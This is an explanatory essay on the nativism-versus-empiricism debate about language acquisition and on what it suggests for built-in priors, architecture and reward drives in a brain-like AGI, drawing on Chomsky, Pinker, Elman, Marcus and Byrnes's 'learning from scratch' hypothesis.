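# What the language nativism debate implies for innate priors in brain-like AGI

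## What "innate" means for language and for a brain-like AGI

Nearly every child masters the grammar of a first language by about the age of five, mostly without lessons. Philosophers have argued since Plato about how much knowledge comes from experience. In the twentieth century, the linguist Noam Chomsky made language the central case, arguing that children are born with a capacity specifically for language. Scholars who agree with him are called nativists. Their opponents, the empiricists, hold that children learn grammar with general abilities they also use for other things.

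The dispute has a counterpart in artificial intelligence. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Steven Byrnes asks what would follow if someone built a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI). This would be an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities that works by the same main principles of learning and motivation as the human brain, whether or not it copies the biology. Its designers would have to decide what to build in before it starts learning. Language is the natural test case because nativists have worked out their arguments about it in the most detail. If a child needs no built-in grammar to learn a language, how much would a brain-like AGI need built in? The answer may be different for the system's abilities than for its motivations.

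### Priors

A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others before it has the data to tell them apart. Bayes' rule puts it in one line:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

The learner's confidence in a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to how well h predicts d, multiplied by the confidence it had in h beforehand. That earlier confidence, P(h), is the prior.

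Suppose someone comes down in the morning and finds the kitchen light on. A forgetful housemate or a burglar may have left it on, and either would explain the light equally well. But the housemate forgets it one night in ten, while a burglar breaks in one night in ten thousand, so the housemate is a thousand times more likely. Further evidence can overturn these odds. If the drawers have also been emptied onto the floor, which half of burglars would do but only one forgetful housemate in a million would, the odds become 500 to one in favor of the burglar.

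Children often face data that fit several rules at once. Pearl gives an invented example in *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, a review for non-linguists. A child must work out whether English speakers have to put "what" at the front of a question ("What did this penguin do?") or may also leave it in place ("This penguin did what?"). Every fronted question fits both rules, and adults rarely tell children which sentences are wrong. The child can still weigh how well each rule predicts what she hears. If fronting were optional and speakers chose it half the time, ten questions in a row would all be fronted only about once in a thousand tries, whereas under the strict rule they always would be. Pearl classes this reasoning as domain-general, meaning it serves many kinds of task, rather than domain-specific, meaning it serves one kind, such as grammar.

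Pearl also warns against confusing "prior" with "innate". A four-year-old brings expectations to a new construction. These are priors, but she may have learned them from three years of listening. Explaining them then requires explaining how she learned them, which may involve priors she learned even earlier. The chain has to end in something built in, since kittens also hear plenty of English but never speak it.

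### The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument

The main argument for nativism about language is that children's input is too thin to explain what they come to know, so something innate must fill the gap. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in five steps:

1. The child's goal is to find the correct generalisation among many candidates.
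2. The speech she hears is finite, noisy and sometimes ambiguous, and does not rule out most of the wrong candidates.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct one all the same.
4. It is not obvious how a purely domain-general learning procedure could pick it out from that input.
5. Children must therefore have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

Chomsky's best-known example concerns yes/no questions. "The man who is tall is in the room" becomes "Is the man who is tall in the room?" A child who had heard only short questions such as "Is the man tall?" might conclude that English moves the first "is" to the front, and would then ask "Is the man who tall is in the room?" According to Dupre's *Innateness and Language* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), children never make that mistake. They move the "is" of the main clause, wherever it falls, and that rule refers to the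 structure of the sentence.

How thin the input is depends on how it is counted. Yang and colleagues estimate that children aged three to five have heard 10 to 50 million words, though the estimates they cite for age five run from 6 to 60 million. Sentences that would separate the two rules make up less than 0.1% of speech to children on one count they report, and 0.22% on their own count. At five words to a sentence, ten million words make two million sentences, and 0.1% of those is 2,000. A three-year-old may not be able to use them, though, and Pearl points out that data a child cannot yet process help her no more than data she has never heard.

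The fifth step combines two claims that Dupre separates, that something is innate and that it is specific to language. The gap between input and knowledge shows at most that general learning mechanisms need some innate supplement, and a further argument is needed to show that the supplement serves only language. The conclusion of Pearl's own version of the argument is weaker still, requiring only "prior knowledge or abilities". An opponent can therefore object in several ways: linguists may have misdescribed what children know, the input may be richer than it looks, general learning may be more powerful, or the innate supplement may serve other tasks as well. Dupre notes, however, that the empiricist has to answer every case, while the nativist needs only one that survives.

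Universal Grammar is the innate, language-specific endowment that nativists say every child uses to learn a language. Some writers use the term more loosely for any innate ability that makes language learnable, and hardly anyone would deny that such an ability exists. Even in the strict sense, its proposed content has changed a lot. In the 1960s, Chomsky proposed that children innately know which kinds of grammatical rule are possible and have a method for choosing among grammars. By the 1980s, the theory consisted of fixed principles plus switches, such as whether a verb comes before or after its object, which a child could set from a few sentences. The Minimalist Program, which Chomsky launched in the 1990s, tries to reduce Universal Grammar to little more than one operation, Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. Dupre attributes much of this reduction to evolutionary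 concerns, since a theory must explain how humans evolved whatever grammar it treats as innate, and language is a recent trait.

### Six ways to be innate

A claim that something is innate is vague unless it specifies a mechanism. In *Rethinking Innateness*, Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996) sorted the possible mechanisms into three levels: representations, architecture and timing. Bates, Elman and colleagues (1998) later summarized the scheme in *Innateness and Emergentism*, matching each level to features of brains and artificial neural networks. They classed the learning rule as part of architecture because they treated it as a property of the individual computing unit. For anyone programming a brain-like AGI, the learning rule deserves its own row. Attention and reward are additions to their scheme, drawn mainly from Byrnes's work.

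| What is innate | In a brain | In an artificial neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | Fine-grained pattern of synapses in the cortex | Connection weights fixed before training |
| Network architecture | Cell types, layers, wiring between regions | Number of units and layers, feedback loops, links between subnetworks |
| Learning rule | How synapses change with experience | Learning algorithm and learning rate |
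| Developmental timing | Schedules of cell division, synaptic growth and pruning | Order of the data, a memory or learning rate that changes during training |
| Attention to certain inputs | Brainstem circuits that turn a newborn towards faces and voices | Extra weight on some inputs |
| Reward | Signals from the hypothalamus and brainstem | Reward function |

Stored knowledge is the strongest form of innateness. A child with innate knowledge of grammar in this sense would have synapses that already encoded, say, the rule for forming questions. Based on experiments in brain development, Elman and colleagues consider this "rarely, if ever, a tenable position" for the cortex, and they expected this conclusion to be the most controversial in their book. The disagreement is partly about their definition of knowledge, which they equate with specific patterns of synaptic connections. By that definition,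 a child whose brain architecture and developmental timing made a certain grammar almost inevitable would still have no innate knowledge of it.

Nativists need not accept that framing. Bates and colleagues hold that strong nativism has to mean detailed wiring in the cortex, because nothing else could carry so much information. But Dupre reports that most recent nativist work treats the innate contribution as a set of constraints on how a language system can develop, which need not be stored facts about grammar. Such constraints might fit better in the architecture row. The evidence against innate synaptic patterns would then count for much less against Universal Grammar than Elman and colleagues supposed, although nativists would still have to say which features of the architecture impose the constraints. Architecture can also shape language without being specific to it. Bates and colleagues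 suggest that the left temporal cortex starts out with a bias toward fine perceptual detail, and that this is enough to make it a usual site of language processing in adults.

Elman showed that timing can affect whether a network learns a grammar. He trained a small recurrent network, which feeds its own previous state back in as input, to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. The sentences contained clauses inside clauses, and verbs had to agree with nouns several words away. The network failed when it was trained on the full range of sentences from the start, but succeeded when Elman gave it simple sentences first. Children don't hear sentences in such an order, so he then included all the sentences from the beginning but gave the network a rapidly fading memory, which he lengthened in stages. At first the network could learn only from short stretches of words,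 but it eventually mastered the grammar, even though none had been built into its weights. The experiment shows that a maturing memory could replace some built-in knowledge, but it used only one toy language and one kind of network, and doesn't establish whether this happens in children.

Attention matters because early learning shapes later learning. *Rethinking Innateness* already contains a model in which a chick comes to follow its mother through a crude "subcortical" bias working together with a "cortical" system that learns. *The brain as a probabilistic transducer* (2021) generalizes this idea, proposing that the innate part of a network largely determines what an agent notices and learns first, and so affects everything it learns later. In *An attentional-bias account of language emergence*, Reynolds applies similar reasoning to speech, arguing that evolution gave human infants no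 special machinery for syntax, but did give them a tendency to treat speech addressed to them, with its eye contact and rhythmic melody, as reliable evidence. Such a bias concerns communication, and arguably language, but contains no grammar.

An innate drive, as Byrnes uses the term, is a built-in source of reward that makes some states attractive or aversive in themselves. The idea extends easily to signals that make some inputs worth attending to. Byrnes (2026), *Two subsystems*, gives an admittedly oversimplified example in which a human and a squirrel have broadly similar learning algorithms. The squirrel's brainstem sends a reward for burying nuts and the human's sends one for gaining social status, so the two learn very different things. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay on Byrnes's work, proposes that evolution may have built many highly specific cost functions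 (measures of error that learning reduces), each training a different part of the cortex. If so, much inborn specialisation could lie in what the brain's learners are trained to do, even if the learners themselves were very similar.

### Innate or learned, specific or general

Whether an ability is innate is a separate question from whether it is specific to one domain, such as language, and all four combinations exist. A mouse's escape from a swooping bird is innate and specific. A rule for strengthening synapses is innate and may serve every kind of learning. Knowing how to spell English words is learned and specific, while the habit of checking one's work is learned and useful almost anywhere.

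The literature on genetic language disorders shows how easily people confuse the two questions. In 1990 the linguist Myrna Gopnik reported on the KE family in London, whose language disorder was inherited in the pattern of a single dominant gene. Gopnik concluded that the affected members had trouble with regular endings, as in "kissed" and "dogs", but remembered irregular forms normally. Newspapers and some scientists took this as evidence of something close to a gene for grammar. Elman and colleagues reexamined the data and found that the contrast in the past tense rested on four verb forms (kissed, walked, went and was). When Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues tested the family much more fully in 1995, affected members did worse than their relatives on all but one of 13 language tests, with regular and irregular forms alike. They also scored about 20 points lower on both verbal and nonverbal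 IQ and had great difficulty copying movements of the mouth and tongue. Nobody doubted that the disorder was genetic, but the fuller data undercut the claim that it was confined to grammar.

The opposite mistake is to infer that a skill or a patch of brain is inborn because it is specialised. Bates and colleagues observe that scans of chess masters show particular areas active at particular points in a game, yet no one concludes that people are born with a brain area for the endgame. They also point out that an injured elbow ruins a person's tennis game even though the elbow is not a device for playing tennis.

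For language, Dupre uses a two-part test. A trait is innate to the extent that the creature's interactions with its surroundings do not explain the trait's structure, even if the trait appears long after birth. Nativism about language also requires that a system dedicated to language supply the rest of the explanation. Under this test, a trait can be both innate and learned. Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but has no instructions for singing one. The bird practises by trial and error until its brainstem judges its own song to be good. It has learned to sing, but nothing in its surroundings taught it the tune, and most people would rightly call the song innate.

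### Learning from scratch

Byrnes's central term, "learning from scratch", draws a different distinction from these terms. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are initially useless to the organism and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. Most neural networks fit this description because engineers start them with random weights. An empty flash drive also fits, although it doesn't generalise at all. A system that learns from scratch can therefore have a strong or a weak prior.

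Learning from scratch is not a blank slate, because it also leaves a lot for genes to specify. Byrnes lists rules for changing connections, rules for computing outputs, a large-scale wiring diagram, and settings such as learning rates that may vary between regions and over development. Of the six ways to be innate, learning from scratch excludes only stored knowledge, and only in the parts of the brain that learn this way. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still qualify. By the same reasoning, so would a patch of cortex with an inborn learning rule suited only to grammar, which would be a form of Universal Grammar. That possibility conflicts with a separate hypothesis, cortical uniformity, which holds that all areas of the cortex run roughly the same learning algorithm with different settings, inputs and connections. Byrnes holds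 both views, but someone could accept learning from scratch and reject cortical uniformity.

Byrnes calls the parts of the brain that he thinks learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem. These are mainly the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex involved in choosing actions), and they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which supplies innate reactions and reward and works from birth. Byrnes offers this division as a hypothesis and expects minor exceptions.

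The way mice flee birds of prey shows why a brain might need both. A dark shape expanding in the upper visual field often means a bird of prey, and mice have a brainstem circuit through which such a shape directly triggers running away. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this reflex into the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own categories and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent expanding dark shapes. The same problem would apply to grammar. If the cortex learns from scratch, no gene can attach a reaction to whichever neurons end up representing auxiliary verbs. The Steering Subsystem could still favour cues that its own simpler sensory circuits can detect, such as a face or the sound of a voice.

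For an AGI, the question of how much must be built in applies separately to the learner's architecture, learning rule and timing, and to what steers the learner. Byrnes thinks that some steering is probably necessary for general intelligence, at least early in training. His candidates are curiosity and perhaps a drive to attend to people, language or technology, because a system driven only by curiosity might spend forever finding patterns in the clouds. He puts the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness in a separate group, which humans have but a competent AGI could lack. Designers could also install drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance.

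No side in the language debate defends a blank slate. Elman and colleagues, whom critics often took for its defenders, call that approach "doomed to failure" and point out that every neural network has constraints before training begins. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, author of one of the most developed non-nativist theories of language, relies on innate systems for pattern recognition, attention, reading other minds and cooperating. Even radical empiricism, as Cain describes it in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, grants people domain-general learning mechanisms. Marcus, who calls himself a "card carrying nativist" in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, guesses that much of what is innate in humans is a variety of learning mechanisms, some of them possibly tailored to language. Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998), in *What Does It Mean to Claim that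 Something Is ‘Innate’?*, say the sides really disagree about how rich and domain-specific the innate part is, and how directly genes and environment shape the result.

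## The case for a language faculty and for built-in structure in AI

Everyone agrees that children are born with something that helps them learn language, so nativists have to say how much is innate and how much of that serves only language. In the 1960s Chomsky thought a great deal was innate and specific to language. By 2002 he had reduced the language-specific part to perhaps one operation. Steven Pinker and other nativists think he conceded too much, and some researchers now make a similar case for building structure into AI.

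### What children know without being told

Nativists have better examples than the famous "Is the man who is tall in the room?" English speakers easily turn "Selim will sell his car" into "What will Selim sell?" But turning "Selim will sell his car and his bike" into "What will Selim sell his car and?" sounds wrong to every speaker, even though the meaning is easy to guess. The linguist John Ross described a family of such restrictions in 1967. Children don't assume that every statement has matching questions, though Dupre explains that they might be expected to, since every "what" question they hear corresponds to some statement. Adults don't normally tell them which questions to avoid. Dupre also finds it hard to think of anything outside language that works like these restrictions.

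A learner might still notice, by the reasoning Pearl applies to "what", that such questions never come up. But their absence suggests that English forbids them only if she would otherwise have expected to hear them, and people would seldom need to ask about half of a pair even if English allowed it. Nativists often also cite Gold's theorem, a 1967 result on the limits of learning from correct sentences alone.

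Some children develop more grammar than they were exposed to. Deaf children in families that don't sign invent gesture systems that share many structural properties with spoken languages. Children who grow up hearing a pidgin, a makeshift code with little grammar, turn it within a generation into a creole with tense marking and clauses inside clauses. The children can't have copied this structure from adults who didn't use it, so something in them must supply it, whether or not that something is specific to language.

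Children's mistakes can be systematic. In English, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" means that he ordered neither. The equivalent Mandarin sentence means that he didn't order at least one of them. Children learning Mandarin start with the English meaning, which they can't have picked up from their parents. This is the safer guess because, if it is wrong, they will eventually hear an adult use the sentence about someone who ordered sushi but not pasta. A child who wrongly started with the looser meaning would never hear anything to contradict it. But any cautious learner has reason to try the narrower meaning first, so this is better evidence for an innate strategy than for one specific to language. In a related test, however, children learning Korean seemed to choose between the meanings at random.

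Chomsky concluded from arguments like these that language develops more through growth than through learning. In *Rules and Representations* (1980), he compared the language faculty to a bodily organ, which needs food and stimulation but develops according to an inborn plan.

### Grammar as an adaptation

Chomsky was much less sure how such an organ could have evolved, and at times suggested that it was a by-product of a larger brain or of unknown physical laws. Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural language and natural selection*, replied that it evolved in the same way as the eye. An eye has a lens, an adjustable opening and a light-sensitive layer in exactly the right place, and only natural selection can explain so many parts fitting together to do one job. They argue that language also has a job, which is to communicate complicated thoughts through a channel that carries one sound at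 a time. Word order separates "man bites dog" from "dog bites man". Phrases keep "large" with "trees" in "large trees grow dark berries". Verb endings place events in time, and pronouns track who is who. Pinker and Bloom list about ten such devices, and an engineer who followed their account literally would build in all ten or so.

Pinker and Bloom argue that a child who tried to work out a grammar by looking for the most useful code would often go wrong, because a grammar is partly arbitrary. It is like the settings that let a computer exchange data with a printer, where either setting works as long as both machines use the same one. Children who say "breaked" and "hitted" already have a simple system that everyone understands, and "hitted" even marks the past more clearly than the adult "hit", yet they switch to the adult forms. Pinker and Bloom infer that children must be programmed to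 conform to the adult code. A strong general tendency to copy other people would explain the switch equally well.

Pinker and Bloom argued mainly against the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who thought of the brain as a general-purpose computer that can do many things evolution never selected for. Gould noted that a computer bought to process the payroll can also play tic-tac-toe. Pinker and Bloom replied that somebody has to reprogram it first, and that parents give children sentences rather than rules, so they suggested that "natural selection was the programmer." They added that no machine could learn such varied tasks from examples alone, and that no psychologically realistic general learner could acquire language. The first claim is out of date, since engineers now use much the same kind of network for text, images and games. The second depends on how much language a child hears, and language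 models have usually been trained on far more.

If selection built a specialised system for language, it may have built others. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language run on modules, which are fast, automatic and closed off from the rest of what a person knows. For example, two equal lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor didn't extend modularity to general reasoning, but evolutionary psychologists did. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Marcus repeats a list of candidates from Pinker that includes intuitive mechanics, intuitive biology, number, fear, food, contamination, kinship, justice and mating.

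Each item on Pinker's list needs separate evidence, because adults can acquire specialised brain areas through learning, as chess masters do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism* points out that even the brain's language network responds to reading, which nobody thinks is innate. The list also mixes knowledge with motives. Intuitive mechanics would help an AGI stack boxes, while fear, kinship and justice affect what a creature wants. Some nativists trace justice to an innate moral grammar. An engineer could accept either the knowledge or the motives and leave out the other.

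### From a full grammar to one operation

Nativists have disagreed just as much about what the language faculty contains. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky argued that to choose among grammars, a child would need a way to analyse sentences, a way to check each candidate grammar against them, and a measure for ranking the candidates. An engineer copying this design would write a specialised program to search through grammars. The enormous number of grammars to search is one reason linguists abandoned this approach.

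The principles and parameters theory of the 1980s made the learner's search for a grammar almost trivial. If each parameter has two settings, 20 parameters give 2²⁰ possible grammars, a little over a million, and the learner has only 20 choices to make. But an engineer would have to build in nearly everything else, including options that any given learner will never use, and evolution would have had to do the same. It is hard to see what advantage our ancestors got from an inborn choice between putting verbs before objects and putting them after. Pinker and Bloom's partial answer is that evolution had no need to fix details such as word order where older, general learning abilities could easily pick them up, so languages could differ.

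In *The Faculty of Language* (2002), Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch divided the language faculty in two. The broad faculty includes everything language uses, such as hearing, vocal control and concepts, much of which other animals share. The narrow faculty is whatever belongs only to humans and only to language. They proposed that it contains only recursion, the ability to put a phrase inside another of the same kind, and the links from recursion to sound and meaning. In "I think he left", for example, one clause is inside another. They also suggested that recursion may first have evolved for something else, such as navigation or number.

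An engineer who accepted this hypothesis would have very little to build in for language alone, but might still have to build in a lot overall. The AGI would need concepts, perception and memory for recursion to work on, and the hypothesis leaves open how much of those is innate. The hypothesis also brings Chomsky closer to the empiricists, who could accept a general ability to handle nested structures without accepting anything like the Universal Grammar of 1965.

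Pinker and the linguist Ray Jackendoff objected in 2005 that most of what needs explaining in language isn't recursive. Their examples include the sound systems of languages, the internal structure of words, case, and subject-verb agreement. They also argued that the human vocal tract shows signs of adaptation to speech, and that learning a word differs from learning a fact. In their view, language evolved piece by piece for communication, and recursion is one piece among many. On this view, an engineer would again have something like the 1990 list to build in. Their reply is convincing against the claim that recursion is all that is special about human language, but less convincing as a case for building in the rest, because a feature can be unique to language and still be learned.

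A current version of nativism returns to the idea of ranking grammars. Katzir (2026), in *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation*, defines Universal Grammar as a programming language and a learning algorithm that all humans are born with. The learner looks for the grammar H that makes this sum as small as possible, given the data D:

|H| + |D : H|

The first term is the length of the grammar, and the second is the length of the data when the grammar is used to compress them. This is Bayes' rule in another form, with shorter grammars getting higher priors. Katzir illustrates it with strings such as *aabbbccddd* and *abbcdd*, which always have as many *c*s as *a*s and as many *d*s as *b*s. A grammar that allows any number of each letter needs four numbers to encode each string, while the correct grammar needs only two. If each number takes three bits, the correct grammar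 saves six bits per string, so five strings would make up for rules that are 30 bits longer.

The programming language matters because it determines which grammars are short. Katzir argues that language models learn badly in this respect because their training rewards only the second term. He also argues that their built-in "language" is unlike the human one. But his definition doesn't limit the human programming language to grammar. If people also use it to plan a journey or work out a family tree, much of his theory could still hold without an innate system specific to language.

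### How genes might do it

Critics have long complained that "innate" only names the gap between what children hear and what they know. They argue that nativism hasn't explained anything unless someone can say how genes put grammar into a brain.

Pinker and Bloom first argue that the genome has plenty of room for Universal Grammar. They put the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees at about 40 million base pairs, which is 10 megabytes at two bits each. This overstates the space available for grammar, because many of those differences have no known effect and others have nothing to do with language. The estimate does answer the narrow objection that the genome is too small.

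They also use a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan to describe how evolution could get there in small steps. An organism has 20 connections, each with two possible settings, and gains nothing unless all 20 are right. If genes set every connection, only about one organism in a million will have the right combination, and sexual reproduction will soon break it up. If genes set only ten and the organism tries out settings for the rest, about one organism in a thousand will have the right innate half. With a thousand random tries, it has roughly a 60% chance of finding the other half. Offspring with more correct connections find the answer sooner, so selection gradually makes learned settings innate. This pressure fades once the remaining settings are easy to learn, so some stay learned. The simulation shows that learning can guide evolution towards innate structure, but nothing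 in it is specific to grammar.

Marcus argues from brain development that genes can assemble a "first draft" of the brain without experience, and that learning later revises it. More than 90% of human genes are active in building the brain, and they direct how cells divide, migrate, die and send out fibres. Geneticists have bred mice whose neurons can't release the chemicals that carry signals between them, and the animals' brains still had their normal basic structure at birth.

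Nativists do not need to look for a gene for grammar, either. Changes in the gene FOXP2 caused the KE family's disorder, but the gene also helps build the heart, lungs and gut. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, genes code for proteins, and what a protein does depends on where and when a cell makes it. In his recent work, Chomsky relies less on genes and attributes part of the structure of language to general laws of growth and computation.

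These replies show that genes can organise a brain in advance, but not how any gene leads to the restriction that rules out "What will Selim sell his car and?" Neuroscientists can say roughly which regions deal with syntax, but can't yet find a particular rule there. Pinker and Bloom themselves note that brain tissue wires itself in similar ways all over the cortex, which makes it harder to see how one patch would come to hold rules of grammar. Still, nobody can fully trace how a beaver's genes lead to its dam, and that is no reason to think beavers learn to build dams from scratch. The missing mechanism weakens nativism most where a rival theory can explain the same knowledge with known mechanisms.

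### Marcus's list for AI

Engineers don't have to pass their designs through a genome. If they know what structure a mind needs, they can write it in. Marcus describes the choice with a formula:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*. Marcus's own list of what AI should start with has ten items, mostly formats:

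- representations of objects
- structured representations, built from parts as an algebraic expression is
- operations over variables, which apply to any value, including new ones
- a distinction between types and tokens, such as dogs in general and this dog
- a capacity to represent sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and individuals that last over time
- affordances, meaning what one can do with an object
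- continuity in space and time
- causality
- translational invariance, so that a pattern counts as the same wherever it appears
- a capacity for weighing costs and benefits

Marcus later added time to the list, and perhaps the ability to infer what others intend. The list contains no rules of English or any other language, and it doesn't specify any goals. A system that can weigh costs and benefits still needs something that determines what counts as a cost.

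An experiment Marcus ran in the 1990s shows why variables are included. He recalls in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, that he trained small networks to output whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never had to output a final 1. A person would have learned the rule "repeat the input", in which the input is a variable.

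His main example from modern AI is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, chess and shogi. DeepMind described its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as starting from a blank slate, but Marcus points out that the programmers had given it the rules, a network design suited to patterns on a board, and a procedure for searching through a tree of possible moves. In November 2019 DeepMind announced MuZero, which matched AlphaZero without being given the rules and also played Atari video games. Designers could therefore remove some of what Marcus thought essential. Because MuZero kept the tree search, his best evidence now supports building in a general method of planning, but it offers little support for building in knowledge of objects or causes.

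When Marcus presented his list of ten in a 2017 debate, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that none of them had to be innate. Marcus concedes that his positive case is the weaker half of his argument, because nobody had systematically tested which innate knowledge helps across many kinds of problems.

Marcus again criticised AI researchers in a September 2025 *New York Times* essay (quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says, 2025) for making systems learn everything from scratch when human minds start with "some core knowledge of the world". In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that combining neural networks with explicit symbols is the most promising route to reliable reasoning. Their proposal concerns algorithms and formats, and someone could adopt it without building in any knowledge of the world. Marcus also told Hoffmann that language models were reaching diminishing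 returns. Their rapid progress since then counts against that forecast, though it doesn't settle what infants start with.

### A child's start-up software

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, make the more cautious proposal that machines should have the "start-up software" that infants have early in life. One part is intuitive physics, including the expectation that objects are solid, hold together and persist. The other is intuitive psychology, the understanding that people have goals and beliefs. A child who watches an expert play a new video game can assume that the player seeks rewards and avoids harm, and so work out which objects are good or bad before playing. They also propose three features of learning: building causal models, combining old parts into new ideas, and getting better at learning with practice.

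They deliberately leave open whether the start-up software is innate or learned in the first months of life. They care that it is in place before harder learning begins. An engineer could therefore program it in or have the system learn it first, perhaps from video of everyday scenes. Unlike Marcus's proposal, read strictly, theirs is compatible with a cortex that learns from scratch.

Tenenbaum, one of the group, has since moved closer to Marcus. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he argues that brains can model the world and choose actions from the start, and that this is why they learn so much from so little. He would give a machine this ability first and add language later. In one of his examples, a program predicts whether a pictured tower of blocks will fall by running a rough physics simulation of the next few moments. It needs no training on falling towers. His colleagues then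 used a language model to turn written descriptions of blocks into simulations, and the program's predictions matched people's almost as well as when it worked from pictures.

Tenenbaum contrasts this with a study in which language models did badly on similar problems, but it came out in January 2025 and is little evidence about today's systems. He raises a more lasting difficulty himself. Researchers wrote at least part of each world model by hand, and nobody does that for a child. His newest prototype writes its own small models as it needs them, for instance to judge each athlete's strength from a few race results. It relies on background knowledge that a language model learned from text, so the part of the system that most resembles common sense is still learned rather than built in.

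## The case for a cortex that learns language from scratch

If children are born without any grammar, some part of them has to be good enough at learning to acquire it. Byrnes thinks that part is mainly the cortex, which on his account learns everything from scratch, including language. This goes well beyond rejecting Universal Grammar, since it also rules out inborn knowledge of faces or objects in the cortex. Byrnes compares the cortex to a memory system, which is useful later in life but not to a newborn, who has nothing to recall yet.

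### Four lines of evidence

Byrnes is confident mostly because the hypothesis helps him explain so much. If the cortex starts out useless, then for every useful thing it does later, he has to explain how it learned to do that and where the training signal came from. He has looked for such explanations for a great many findings in psychology and neuroscience, and he keeps finding ones that satisfy him. He argues that such a restrictive assumption should have led him to a dead end quickly if it were false. Outsiders will find this evidence hard to weigh, though, because Byrnes both picks the findings and judges the explanations. He also imagines a songbird that practises until its own brainstem rewards its song, which has a partial counterpart in nature. In 2016, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues found that some dopamine neurons in songbirds send what look like reward signals for good singing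 specifically to the system that controls the voice.

The hypothesis also predicts that anything useful newborns do without having learned it comes from outside the cortex, mainly from the brainstem and hypothalamus. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph concluded in 2023 that the cortex doesn't control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, but gains control slowly over the first year and beyond.

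Apparent counterexamples, such as newborn imitation, may be compatible with Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since they also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Even a genuine ability may be learned, since a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds and learning may begin in the womb. If the ability is innate, the brainstem may be producing it, which the hypothesis allows. None of this is much direct evidence about grammar, and a nativist can reply that innate grammar matures in the second or third year, just as teeth appear after birth.

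The third line of evidence is cortical uniformity. Zhu (2020), in *How uniform is the neocortex?*, traces the idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who observed in 1978 that the areas for hearing, touch, movement and language look remarkably alike. Mountcastle proposed that they all perform the same basic operation and that an area's connections determine its function. Byrnes adds that the evolutionarily older parts of the cortex have about three layers of cells and the newer parts about six, with a fairly smooth gradation between them. Two unrelated algorithms would not blend like that, because small changes could not turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles while keeping it useful at every step. An engineer can, however, gradually shrink some layers of a neural network until they vanish, and the network can still learn at every stage.

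Byrnes's last argument is that some of the brain's wiring seems to be random on a small scale, which would force the neurons it feeds to learn from scratch. Suppose a restaurant chain wants to predict sales at a new site from local unemployment, grocery prices and restaurant ratings. It could mix these figures at random in thousands of ways, then train a simple network to find the mixtures that predict sales. Most mixtures would be useless, but a few would help by luck. Neuroscientists use the term "pattern separation" for this kind of mixing, and they think tiny neurons called granule cells perform it in the cerebellum, the hippocampus and many areas of the cortex. If the mixing is random, genes cannot prepare the neurons that receive the mixed signals for what those signals will mean.

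Byrnes has some reason to think the wiring is random. An adult's cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, and he finds it hard to imagine a genome of less than a gigabyte specifying each one's connections. Genetically identical fruit flies also differ in the wiring of the neurons that do the same job.

The argument is weaker for the cortex, where most language processing happens. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that neighbouring granule cells in sensory areas respond to similar things, so a random choice among neighbours would make little difference, and evolution could still prepare the neurons that receive their signals. The commenter also mentions that when experimenters kept animals' eyelids shut so that they had never seen anything, neurons in their visual cortex already responded to edges at particular angles. Byrnes suggests that waves of activity in the retina before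 birth may serve as artificial training data, and blocking the waves does badly disrupt the visual cortex. This would reconcile the finding with learning from scratch, but only by adding another innate ingredient, a set of practice images, and it is hard to think of an equivalent source of practice sentences.

### From uniformity to learning from scratch

Someone could accept cortical uniformity without accepting that the cortex learns from scratch, but Byrnes argues that the first makes the second very likely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

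1. All areas of the cortex run roughly the same algorithm.
2. In adults, different areas do very different jobs, such as seeing, planning movements and understanding sentences.
3. Something other than the basic algorithm must therefore account for the differences.
4. One learning algorithm can come to do very different jobs if it receives different inputs and training signals. Engineers have trained the same type of network to produce text, images, music and the movements of robots.
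5. The areas of the cortex therefore probably differ mainly because of what each has learned.

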